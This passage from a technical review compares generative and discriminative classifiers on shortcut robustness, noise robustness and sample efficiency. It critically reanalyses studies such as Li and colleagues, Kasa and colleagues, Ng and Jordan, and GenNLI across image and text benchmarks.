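The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while the smallest ResNet has 26 million. Li and colleagues tested whether size explains the difference in performance by training larger ResNets. This did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first of two increases in size helped. The results show no trend towards closing the gap, but the largest ResNet has only about 60 million parameters, so the test does not compare models of equal size. Size is better controlled on CivilComments, where the discriminative encoder was larger than the generative model (67 million parameters against 42 million) and a separate comparison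 of training objectives used identical Transformers.

The image encoder is a second possible advantage. Before the diffusion model processes a picture, a separate network pretrained on other images compresses it from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Li and colleagues replaced this network with principal component analysis, a linear method, which they fitted to each dataset's own training images. It compresses each patch of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers. Accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and results on CelebA also improved. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect, which is fair across the three datasets. But on Waterbirds, replacing it removed more than a third of the diffusion model's lead over the best baseline, leaving a lead of almost 29 points.

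Li and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining only for CelebA. They fine-tuned a ResNet that had first learned to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which gave better results than training from scratch but did not reach the effective robustness of the generative classifier. Waterbirds would be a more informative test, since ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on Waterbirds, although its training data contained no exceptions to the background shortcut. Li and colleagues' ResNet, trained from scratch, reached only 32.2% even though its training data did contain exceptions. Training from scratch makes the comparison fair, but people working with photographs would normally avoid training a discriminative classifier this way.

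Methods that use group labels do considerably better on CelebA than any classifier in the table. Sagawa and colleagues trained on equal numbers of images from each group and reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 69.4% for the generative classifier. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores gave 83.2%. The networks and training procedures differ, so the comparison is inexact. The generative classifier is not the most robust option on CelebA, but it has the advantage of needing no group labels. A diffusion model could also be trained on group-balanced data, which Li and colleagues did not try.

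### What diffusion models learn about rare combinations

As an informal check on CelebA, Li and colleagues generated images of "blond" people from the same starting noise at successive points in training. In the last image, the person had become a man. They interpret this as a sign that the model was learning a weaker association between hair colour and gender. Such samples are a convenient way to inspect a generative classifier, but samples from one starting point cannot show how often the model associates hair colour with gender.

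The most recent work on conditional diffusion models suggests that they do learn spurious associations. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) describes how models conditioned on a label and other attributes generate distorted samples for combinations that are rare in the training data. A waterbird on land is one such combination. If a diffusion classifier models waterbirds on land poorly, its denoising error under the correct label will be too high.

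Sakurai and Yamanishi's remedy is to fine-tune the model with more weight on rare combinations of label and attribute. The weight is p(label)/p(label|attribute), the same correction that Puli and colleagues apply to discriminative training, so the attribute must be known and recorded. Sakurai and Yamanishi used samples from the corrected model to train other classifiers, which then treated groups more equally, but they did not test the corrected model itself as a classifier.

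The noise used in diffusion training might also help, independently of the task of predicting the input. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, studied images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21% of its decisions, compared with 78% when they trained the same discriminative network on images with diffusion-style noise. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes, so a network trained on noisy images learns to use the shapes.

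Li and colleagues trained their ResNets on randomly flipped and cropped images, but without diffusion noise. Some of the generative classifier's advantage on image benchmarks could therefore come from the noise. On Camelyon17, for instance, noise might hide fine details of how a hospital prepares its slides, though not an overall difference in colour. Training the ResNets with diffusion noise would test this. The explanation cannot apply to CivilComments, where the generative classifier was an ordinary language model.

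### Medical images

The three image benchmarks on which the generative classifier did better in-distribution are not representative of images in general. Favero and colleagues compared seven discriminative networks with diffusion classifiers on class-balanced sets of chest X-rays and skin lesion photographs.

| Classifier | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best discriminative network | 91.6% | 95.9% |
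| Best diffusion model trained from scratch | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, without fine-tuning | 48.8% | 39.7% |

The diffusion models that Favero and colleagues trained from scratch were 4 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the best discriminative network. Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained image generator, came close on skin lesions after fine-tuning. Favero and colleagues did little tuning and no data augmentation for the diffusion models, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. They tested on random samples from the datasets they trained on, so the results don't show whether the diffusion models are more robust.

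Emma Stanley, Nils Forkert and Matthias Wilms (2025) studied robustness using a diffusion classifier and synthetic brain images. They had earlier developed a way to generate such images with known signs of disease and known sources of bias (Stanley, Wilms and Forkert, 2023). With synthetic images, researchers know exactly which feature is the shortcut, whereas a real scan may contain several that nobody has noticed. Kasa and colleagues (2025) cite the 2025 study alongside Li and colleagues' as evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. The study is, according to its title, "an initial investigation", and a shortcut added to synthetic scans may be easier to model than the differences between real scanners or hospitals.

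### Controlled tests with a strong shortcut

Kasa and colleagues (2026) object that most of the favourable evidence comes from images and that few studies match the two kinds of classifier in size and training. They first compared two small networks on artificial data in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, a level they chose as a stress test. They evaluated the networks both on data with the same correlation and on data without the shortcut. The discriminative network had the higher worst-group accuracy.

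The discriminative network's decision boundary was almost straight and followed the core feature, while the generative network's was curved and favoured the majority group. Network size does not explain the difference, because the generative network had more parameters in every configuration. With 64 noise features, it did worse despite having 42,372 parameters, compared with 25,346 for the discriminative network.

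Another of their results indicates that the generative network had learned a poor model of the data. Making the core feature more informative improved the discriminative network's accuracy but hardly changed the generative network's. An exact generative model would have improved too, because a more informative core feature contributes more to the log-odds. Kasa and colleagues also attribute the lack of improvement to errors in the estimated probabilities.

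Kasa and colleagues argue that architecture cannot be the cause, because small Transformers gave the same result. But the generative Transformer also predicts each feature with a single normal distribution, so its poor model of the shortcut could explain the result there too.

### Film reviews in two styles

Language models do not have this limitation, so the tests on text are more relevant to real generative classifiers. Kasa and colleagues started from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in Gen Z slang or imitation Shakespearean English. In one version of the training data, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean style. Other versions had weaker correlations, with shares as low as 50%, at which point style carried no information about sentiment.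 In the test data, they assigned the styles at random.

A generative classifier built on GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every level of spurious correlation, and the difference grew with the correlation. At a correlation of 90%, the GPT-2 classifier got almost none of the worst group right, while BERT got about 27%. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%.

That overall figure presumably comes from data that still contain the correlation between style and sentiment. It cannot come from the test data with random styles. If the labels there are roughly balanced, each combination of style and sentiment makes up about a quarter of the examples, so a model that gets one combination entirely wrong is right at most about 75% of the time. On data with the correlation, GPT-2 did about as well as a classifier that used only the style, which would also be right 90% of the time.

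Kasa and colleagues considered whether GPT-2 might be bad at Shakespearean English, but rejected this explanation because poor understanding should lower accuracy on positive and negative Shakespearean sentences alike. However, 90% of the Shakespearean sentences in training were negative, so a model that could not understand such a sentence would do best to guess "negative". It would then get nearly all the negative ones right and nearly all the positive ones wrong. The low score shows that GPT-2 relied on style, but not whether it could not recognise the sentiment or gave it too little weight.

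Style may also be an especially harmful shortcut for a model that scores every word. With the 90% correlation, style in an exact model would change the odds between the labels by a factor of nine at most, however long the sentence. Once the first few words have made the style clear, another "doth" is equally likely under either label. A language model that learns this imperfectly continues to count the style as new evidence. If each of twenty words favoured the same label by a factor of only 1.2, they would change the odds by a factor of 38. This would explain why the generative classifier did so badly with a cue that runs through the whole text, but it remains a hypothesis because Kasa and colleagues do not report how much each word contributed.

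They summarise the result as showing that generative classifiers do worse when the shortcut is highly "available". The term comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes a feature's availability (how easily a model can extract it) from its predictivity (how well it indicates the label). The film-review experiment varies predictivity, but the two styles are equally easy to recognise in all versions of the data, so it does not show the effect of availability.

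Hermann and colleagues also propose a measure that would help here. They calculate how much more a model relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier for the training data would. Worst-group accuracy doesn't adjust for this, even though with a 90% correlation the best possible classifier would also use the style when the sentiment was unclear.

### Two conflicting results on CivilComments

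CivilComments is the only benchmark that both groups of researchers used. The table gives Kasa and colleagues' results as accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. The first three columns show models trained from scratch, with about 3, 30 and 120 million parameters.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
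| GPT-2 (generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2 (pseudo-generative) | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| BERT-style masked model (pseudo-generative) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The generative classifier scores lower than BERT in every column, but in Li and colleagues' test it scored eight points higher than the discriminative encoder. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' language model has 42 million parameters, which puts it between the medium and large models here.

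A better explanation may be that the two generative classifiers label comments toxic at different rates. Li and colleagues' classifier was right on 79.8% of comments, well below the accuracy of calling every comment non-toxic, so it seems to label many comments toxic. Kasa and colleagues' large classifier was right on 90.0%, slightly above that level, so it seems to label few. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, this difference alone could reverse the ranking.

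The two classifiers may have used different label priors. Li and colleagues' text classifier omits the prior. Kasa and colleagues say they assume the labels are equally common, but the sum in their formula starts at the label token. Taken literally, the formula adds log p(y) to the score, which makes a prediction of "toxic" less likely.

A simple model shows how large the effect of the prior could be. Suppose a classifier without a prior correctly labels 79.8% of toxic comments and 79.8% of non-toxic ones, and its log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. About 11.4% of the comments in Kasa and colleagues' test data are toxic. Including that prior would raise accuracy to 90.8% and lower the share of toxic comments detected to 35%. The large generative model has similar results, with 90.0% accuracy and 36.7% worst-group accuracy. Real log-likelihood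 ratios are often too extreme, which would make the prior matter less. Still, the two sets of results could come from almost the same classifier with a different threshold.

We can check part of this explanation, because Kasa and colleagues also report weighted F1 scores. From the F1 score, the accuracy and the share of toxic comments, we can estimate how many toxic comments each model detected. Rounding makes the estimates below uncertain by about three points.

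| Model | Toxic comments detected | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 50% | 42.2% | 8 |
| GPT-2 (generative), large | 43% | 36.7% | 6 |
| BERT, pretrained | 55% | 44.8% | 11 |
| GPT-2 (generative), pretrained | 37% | 32.8% | 4 |

All four models labelled about 95% or more of the non-toxic comments correctly, so the worst group almost certainly consists of toxic comments. The generative classifiers did badly on this group mainly because they missed toxic comments of every kind. If a classifier used identity words as a shortcut, its accuracy should differ between the worst group and toxic comments in general, and this difference is no larger for the generative classifiers than for BERT. Kasa and colleagues' results on CivilComments therefore show that their generative classifiers detected less toxicity, but they are not good evidence that these classifiers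 relied more on identity words.

The same argument weakens Li and colleagues' result. A classifier that labels many comments toxic will do well on groups of toxic comments even if identity words influence it. To compare the two kinds of classifier fairly, one would set their thresholds so that both detect the same share of toxic comments overall, and then compare their results on each group.

The training procedures also differ. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings and selected models by class-balanced accuracy. Kasa and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00002, for all their text models and selected them by weighted F1, which gives most weight to non-toxic comments. That rate is typical for fine-tuning pretrained models but low for training from scratch, so the generative models may have been undertrained. Results for discriminative models also vary a lot with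 such choices. Among those trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy ranges from 35.7% for Li and colleagues' autoregressive model to 58.1% for their class-balanced encoder.

The pseudo-generative GPT-2 models had the best worst-group accuracy in the table at medium and large size, but after pretraining the same design did worse than BERT. Each figure comes from only one random seed, so it is hard to tell which of these differences would replicate.

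### Robustness to random noise in the text

Test data can also differ from training data in ways that don't involve shortcuts. In their 2025 comparison, Kasa and colleagues deleted random tokens from test sentences or replaced them with random other tokens, and measured the percentage of noise at which each model's F1 score fell by 10%. The table gives this noise percentage, averaged over nine datasets, for models trained from scratch. A higher percentage means a more robust model.

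| Model | Deletion, 6 layers | Deletion, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 47.8% | 51.1% | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| Generative, autoregressive | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Pseudo-generative, autoregressive | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Pseudo-generative, masked | 46.7% | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Text diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |

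The generative classifier tolerated less noise than the discriminative encoder in all four comparisons, though by only about a point in one. Text diffusion, which learns to restore masked words, was the most robust model in three of the four. Kasa and colleagues list it as generative, but at test time it uses the text to fill in a masked label, so it predicts the label from the input, as the pseudo-generative models do.

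These results are consistent with the claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, because random deletions and replacements do not reverse a correlation between a feature and the label. But they weaken any broader claim that modelling the input makes a text classifier robust. Small errors in the probability of each random token may add up over a sentence, as with the noise features in the artificial data.

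## How the accuracy gap depends on training data and model size

The generative text classifiers above were usually less accurate than the discriminative ones on ordinary test data. This gap depends on how much training data there is, how well the generative model can represent the input, and how large the models are. With little training data, the generative classifiers can be more accurate.

Efron (1975) studied a case that favours generative classifiers, in which each class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, as discriminant analysis assumes. Discriminant analysis and logistic regression then approach the same boundary as the training set grows, but discriminant analysis needs fewer examples because it also learns from how the inputs are distributed. Logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient, so it needs about one and a half to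 two times as many examples for the same accuracy.

### A faster approach to a higher limit

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes without assuming that the model of the input was correct. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each label. With binary features, training it only requires counting how often each feature occurs under each label. Both classifiers predict the label from a weighted sum of the features.

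Ng and Jordan proved that, as the training set grows, logistic regression approaches an error no higher than the one naive Bayes approaches. But to get within a fixed distance of its limit, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, the number of features, while naive Bayes can need a number proportional only to log n to get equally close to its own limit.

The proof assumes that logistic regression chooses the weighted sum of the input features that makes the fewest training errors. With unlimited data, it therefore finds the best weighted sum, so it is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, which also chooses a weighted sum.

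The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the chance that one estimated frequency is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2e^(−0.005m). There are 2n frequencies, so the chance that any of them is off by this much is at most

4n e^(−0.005m)

Keeping this below 5% takes about 1,800 examples per class with 100 features, and about 2,700 with 10,000 features. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, and in the worst case it needs a hundred times as many examples when there are a hundred times as many features.

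Even when each frequency is estimated accurately, the small errors add up over the features and can make predictions inaccurate, so the theorem needs further conditions. Neither label can be very rare, and no feature can be almost always present or almost always absent under a label. A fixed fraction of the features must depend on the label, and the features must not be so strongly related that their contributions rise and fall together. Under these conditions, the total evidence for the correct label usually grows in proportion to the number of features n and outweighs the accumulated errors.

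Li and colleagues' simulated data do not meet these conditions, since only two of the 1,026 features depend on the label. Their LDA also estimates a full covariance matrix, and Ng and Jordan point out that this takes a number of examples proportional to n. So the theorem does not explain why LDA did well on these data with as few as 16 examples.

Ng and Jordan tested their prediction on 15 small datasets from a public repository, averaging results over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was usually more accurate with small training sets and logistic regression with large ones, a pattern they called two regimes. In a few cases logistic regression did not catch up with naive Bayes, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would with more data.

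### Why a wrong model of the input raises the limit

Naive Bayes has a higher limiting error when it counts the same evidence more than once. In the comment-moderation example, mentioning a demographic group tripled the odds that a comment was toxic. Suppose the classifier instead receives three identity words that always occur together. Naive Bayes treats them as independent and multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

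A comment that mentions the group but contains no insulting word has a 20% probability of being toxic. Naive Bayes now estimates 69%, so it labels all such comments toxic. Its overall error rises from 13.2% to 24.0%, which is worse than the 20% error from labeling every comment non-toxic. More data would not help, because every frequency in the calculation is already exact. Logistic regression avoids the problem by giving each word a third of the weight.

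Here the repeated evidence came from the spurious feature. If the classifier counted the insulting word three times instead, the error would rise only to 14.0%, and the mention of a group would have less influence on the decision. A wrong model of the input can therefore increase or reduce reliance on a shortcut, depending on which features are redundant. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) cites theoretical work by Liang and Jordan (2008) for the general point that errors in the model of the input harm generative classifiers but not discriminative ones.

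### Objections to the two regimes

*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats the usual conclusion that naive Bayes should beat logistic regression only when samples are small. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, argued that this pattern is less reliable than usually claimed and objected to using naive Bayes as the generative counterpart of logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent and logistic regression does not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the direction of prediction with the effect of the strength of the assumptions. For continuous features, discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix is a closer match to logistic regression.

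They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets. Of the eight with continuous features, all showed two regimes when discriminant analysis assumed independent features, and six did when it used a full covariance matrix. Three of the seven with discrete features showed the same pattern. In simulations where the data met the assumptions of discriminant analysis, it did best at every training set size. Where the data strongly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative classifiers learned faster.

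These tests had limited power to contradict the theory. The simulated data had only two features, too few to show how the required number of examples grows with the number of features. On the real datasets, Xue and Titterington left out training sets with fewer examples than predictors, where the generative classifier would probably have had its largest advantage. They also suggest, plausibly, that a simple model learns quickly because it has less to estimate, even if its assumptions are wrong. On this account, naive Bayes learns quickly because it ignores dependence between features, and a more realistic generative model could learn more slowly.

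Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theorem to more than two labels and to the logistic loss that people actually use, since logistic regression does not minimise the number of errors directly. Let ν be the amount by which the best linear classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. When the loss is close enough to its minimum, they show that

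excess error ≤ √(2 × (excess loss + ν))

where "excess" means the amount above the best linear classifier. The comparison of log n with n still holds, but the guarantee for logistic regression cannot bring its error closer to the limit than √(2ν). If ν is 0.005, that is ten percentage points, so the theorem is useful only where a linear classifier is nearly ideal.

This may be true of the features that a large pretrained network computes from an image. Zheng and colleagues took seven such networks, left them unchanged, and trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on their outputs for two datasets of small photographs. Naive Bayes approached its limiting error faster in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but it was more accurate with little data in only about half of them, since a classifier that learns faster can still be less accurate if its limiting error is too high.

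The two regimes appeared for all three networks that learned from labels or captions, and less often for the four that learned from images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that features learned from labels vary more within each class, which would make them easier for naive Bayes. Their measurements fit this explanation only partly, because two of the networks trained on images alone had the highest values of the quantity they measured.

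### Recurrent networks

Neural language models do not treat words as independent, so they should avoid some of the double counting. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) tested this with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. One generative version used a separate network for each label, and the other used a single network with the label as an extra input. The table gives the accuracy on six datasets with 115,000 to 1.4 million training texts each, using the better generative version for each dataset.

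| Dataset | Naive Bayes | Generative LSTM | Discriminative LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.0% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Sogou news | 86.3% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Yelp, two ratings | 86.0% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Yelp, five ratings | 51.4% | 52.7% | 59.6% |
| DBpedia | 96.0% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 68.7% | 70.5% | 73.7% |

The generative LSTM came closer than naive Bayes to the discriminative LSTM's accuracy on five of the six datasets, but it was still 1.4 to 6.9 points behind. With 5 to 1,000 training examples per label, the single-network generative LSTM was more accurate than the discriminative one in almost all cases, except on AG News. Ng and Jordan had found the same pattern, but their proof does not cover these networks.

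Yogatama and colleagues hypothesised that generative classifiers would also perform better when the data change. They tested this by introducing the labels one at a time, without retraining the models on earlier examples. On DBpedia, which has 14 labels, the generative classifier with a separate network for each label reached 94.8% accuracy and the discriminative one 8.3%. The discriminative classifier predicted the newest label for everything, while the generative classifier added a network for each new label and left the existing ones unchanged.

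In another test, the researchers removed one label's examples from training and described the label only by a word vector, a numerical representation of its meaning. The discriminative classifier never predicted the missing label. The generative classifier's predictions of that label were correct, but they covered only about 1% of its examples. After further training on its own predictions, the generative classifier found 83% of the sports articles in AG News but almost none of the Yahoo questions about family and relationships.

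Both tests use labels that are new to the model. Neither reverses a correlation between a feature and a label, so they provide no evidence about shortcuts.

### Natural language inference with few examples

*Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces GenNLI, a generative classifier that predicts the hypothesis from the premise and the label, with a uniform label prior. Its training ends with discriminative fine-tuning. The table compares its accuracy on SNLI with the accuracy of ESIM, a discriminative recurrent network, and RoBERTa, a pretrained discriminative Transformer.

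| Training examples per label | GenNLI | ESIM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5% | 38.4% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 38.6% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 75.9% |
| 1,000 | 64.2% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Full training set | 82.2% | 87.6% | 91.7% |

GenNLI was more accurate than both pretrained models with up to 100 examples per label, but RoBERTa was 15 points ahead at 500. Pretraining therefore leaves only a small range of training set sizes in which GenNLI would be the better choice. That range may be even smaller, because the pretrained models made only ten passes over the data, which is very little training when there are only 15 examples in total.

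GenNLI could also copy words from the premise, which suits a dataset where the two sentences share many words. Without copying, its accuracy on the full SNLI dataset fell from 82.2% to 74.4%. Some of GenNLI's advantage over ESIM may therefore come from copying rather than from generative training.

To test robustness to wrong labels, Ding and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels in two small datasets with two labels each. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, flipping 30% of the labels lowered GenNLI's accuracy from 72.9% to 70.0%. InferSent, another discriminative recurrent network, fell from 73.1% to 61.7%. RoBERTa fell from 87.1% to 76.8%, a larger drop than GenNLI's, but it remained more accurate than GenNLI.

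With 50% of the labels flipped, GenNLI had the highest accuracy, at 68.5% compared with 66.5% for RoBERTa. But randomly flipping half the labels in a two-label dataset removes all information about which label is correct, so no method can learn the task from them. GenNLI's result may come from model selection, because Ding and colleagues chose training settings by accuracy on a validation set with correct labels and, for these datasets, reported accuracy on the same set. The results with 30% of the labels flipped are better evidence of robustness to noise.

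They also removed 90% of one label's training examples. GenNLI was then more accurate than InferSent in every case, though its margin on MNLI was only 0.2 to 3.4 points. RoBERTa was more accurate than both in all but one case. The label prior probably contributed to GenNLI's advantage over InferSent, because GenNLI treats the labels as equally common while InferSent learns the skewed frequencies. Correcting InferSent's output for the training frequencies would show how much of the difference remains.

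"Robust" in the title refers to these three conditions. All the main tests used data from the same source as the training data. Ding and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on another, and say in a footnote that they found no consistent trend.

GenNLI predicts the hypothesis, whereas Asael and colleagues' classifier predicts the premise, so GenNLI is still exposed to the hypothesis-only bias. A word such as "not" in the hypothesis still counts as evidence for contradiction. When Ding and colleagues made GenNLI predict the premise instead, its accuracy on SNLI fell from 82.2% to 77.1%. They suggest that predicting the hypothesis works better because it matches how workers wrote the dataset. Losing the clues in the hypothesis alone could also explain part of the drop.

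### Transformers of three sizes

The 2025 comparison by Kasa and colleagues is the broadest test of the two regimes with Transformers. It covers five kinds of model, nine datasets, seven training set sizes from 128 examples to the full data, and three model sizes, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 2,835 training runs. Kasa and colleagues trained all models from scratch and measured weighted F1. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, cites the study for comparing the main model families together.

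| Model size | Little training data | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All models close to chance | Discriminative encoder best |
| 6 layers | Text diffusion best | Discriminative encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 layers | Generative classifier and text diffusion ahead of the encoder | Pseudo-generative masked model best |

The generative classifier had an advantage with little data only when the model was large enough. Among the one-layer models, only the discriminative encoder kept improving as the training set grew. A one-layer generative model may not have the capacity to learn both how texts are written and how they depend on the label, while a discriminative encoder can use all its capacity to predict the label.

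With 12 layers and the full training sets, the masked model beat the discriminative encoder on all nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to predict words as well as labels acts like pretraining and helps the model generalise. So learning about the input can improve accuracy even with plenty of labels, if the model predicts the label from the text at test time. However, four of the nine full training sets have fewer than 10,000 examples.

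The encoder trained for 30 passes over the data, the masked model for 200, and the generative classifier for up to 100, while text diffusion trained for 200,000 updates. If these settings also applied to the smallest training sets, the encoder received at most 120 updates on 128 examples, and too little training could explain some of its disadvantage with little data. Kasa and colleagues did check model size, and enlarging the encoder to match the diffusion model made no difference.

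A fairer test of the direction of prediction compares the generative classifier with its pseudo-generative counterpart, which has the same architecture and training settings. With little data, the generative version was generally more accurate and varied less between runs, but with full data, the pseudo-generative version did better. Scoring the text under each label therefore seems to help when examples are scarce, beyond any benefit from learning to predict text.

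### Learning quickly and resisting shortcuts

Neither the 2025 comparison nor GenNLI's main experiments tested whether the classifiers relied on shortcuts. Their results on small training sets measure in-distribution performance, and a classifier that learns the training distribution quickly also learns its spurious correlations quickly.

Whether fast learning helps depends on how much the exact posterior for the training data relies on the shortcut. When the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly, as in Li and colleagues' main simulation, the exact posterior barely relies on the shortcut, so a classifier that needs less data to approach it also tends to rely less on the shortcut. When the core feature is much noisier, even the exact posterior gets many minority examples wrong, and a classifier that approaches it sooner will only start making these errors sooner.

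Lewis and Fan's question-answering test used training sets that were both small and biased, so their generative model may have done better because it avoided the shortcut or because it learned more from about 1,000 questions. Training the same models on 1,000 questions without the shortcut would help to separate these explanations. If the generative model still led by a similar margin, its advantage would come mainly from needing less data.

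## Why predicting a whole input is harder than predicting its label

Asael and colleagues' classifier was 20 points less accurate on SNLI than the discriminative classifier, even though it was trained on more than half a million sentence pairs, so a shortage of training data cannot explain its low accuracy. The training objective partly explains it. Most of the loss in predicting a premise is unrelated to the label, so a model can come close to the lowest possible loss while ignoring the label.

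### How many bits the label can save

If a model gives probability p to what actually occurs, the cost of that prediction is −log₂ p bits, for example one bit at a probability of 1/2 and two bits at 1/4. A language model's usual training loss is this cost, apart from the base of the logarithm. Rearranging Bayes' rule and taking logarithms gives

log₂ p(x|y) − log₂ p(x) = log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y)

The left side is the number of bits that knowing the label saves in predicting the input. Since p(y|x) is at most 1, the saving cannot exceed −log₂ p(y). With three equally common labels, this limit is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In general, the average saving is at most the entropy of the label, which is the average of −log₂ p(y) over the examples.

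An SNLI premise has about 14 words. If we assume 5 bits per word for illustration, predicting the premise takes 70 bits, and ignoring the label increases the model's loss by at most about 2%. Cutting the bits per word by 3% would reduce the loss by more than using the label perfectly. Training therefore rewards fluency and word choice far more than the difference that decides the class. The label's share of the loss is even smaller when inputs are long and one class is rare. If 11.4% of comments are toxic, the label has an entropy of 0.51 bits, which is 0.2% of the 250 bits needed to predict a 50-word comment.

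A discriminative classifier can save the same number of bits, because the right side of the equation is its gain over always predicting the label frequencies. But its loss consists only of those bits, so all of its training goes toward saving them.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) make this argument for images in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They add that a model can have a higher loss from using the label badly than from ignoring it, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Suppose a three-label model is right and certain on 90% of examples, and on the rest gives the correct label a probability of one in a million. Each mistake adds about 20 bits of loss, which averages to 2 bits over all examples. A model that gives each label equal probability has a lower average loss, 1.58 bits, even though its guesses are random.

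The same calculation applies to shortcuts. Suppose there are two balanced labels, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and a core feature that always matches the label. Knowing the label saves 0.53 bits in predicting the shortcut. If the core feature comes later in the text, the model can already partly guess it from the shortcut, so the label saves only 0.47 bits in predicting the core feature, instead of a full bit. A generative classifier's total loss stays high, as follows from the saturation argument, but a shortcut still reduces the benefit of learning how the core feature depends on the label.

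### The few words that decide the label

In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations, annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. Asael and colleagues found that the annotators highlighted less than 21% of the words in the average premise, or about three out of 14. This average excludes premises with no highlighted words, so the true share is lower. The pattern was similar for inference models. When Asael and colleagues estimated how much each premise word contributed to a model's decision, more than 70% of the words scored between −0.1 and 0.1, and fewer than 6% scored above 0.3 or below −0.3.

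The other words would do no harm if the model gave them the same probability under every label, because they would cancel out in the comparison. In practice the estimates differ slightly between labels, and the errors add up. Suppose a premise favours the correct label over the next most likely one by 2 bits, and the model's estimate of this difference has an independent, normally distributed error for each word, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. If only the three relevant words contributed errors, the model would choose the wrong label about 1% of the time. With errors from all 14 words, it would choose the wrong label 14% of the time. A discriminative classifier can avoid this by learning to give the other eleven words no weight.

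Asael and colleagues also had their model write premises for the hypotheses in the test set. These premises scored 0.11 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The low score is weak evidence of poor modelling, because many premises fit the same hypothesis and label, so even a perfect model would rarely write the one in the dataset. The generated premises' lack of variety is stronger evidence. They scored 0.80 on self-BLEU, which measures how similar the texts in a collection are to one another, compared with 0.59 for the original premises.

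For the hypothesis "the woman is young", the model generated sentences about an elderly woman on a bench for "contradiction", a young woman walking down the street for "entailment", and a woman in a red shirt on a bench for "neutral". All three fit their labels. The model had learned how the label should change the sentence in this case, but filled in the rest with stock details about clothes and benches.

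Rare words add to the difficulty. Lewis and Fan point out that guessing what a rare word means from its parts is easier than predicting that it will occur. A discriminative model needs only the rough meaning, while a generative one has to give the exact word a probability. A name that occurs once in a million words takes about 20 bits to encode, many times more than knowing the label could save. If the model can copy the name from a 150-word passage, encoding it takes only about 7 bits, even when every word in the passage is treated as equally likely. Lewis and Fan's question-answering model can both copy words and build them from their spelling. Without copying, its exact-match score on SQuAD's development set fell from 76.8% to 71.9%, and without the spelling component it fell to 74.3%.

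### Two parts of the accuracy loss

Asael and colleagues tested their classifier with different priors, so the loss in accuracy can be split into parts. One version combines the likelihood of the premise with a learned hypothesis-only prior, so it can use all the information available to the discriminative classifier, including the bias. The other uses a uniform prior. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

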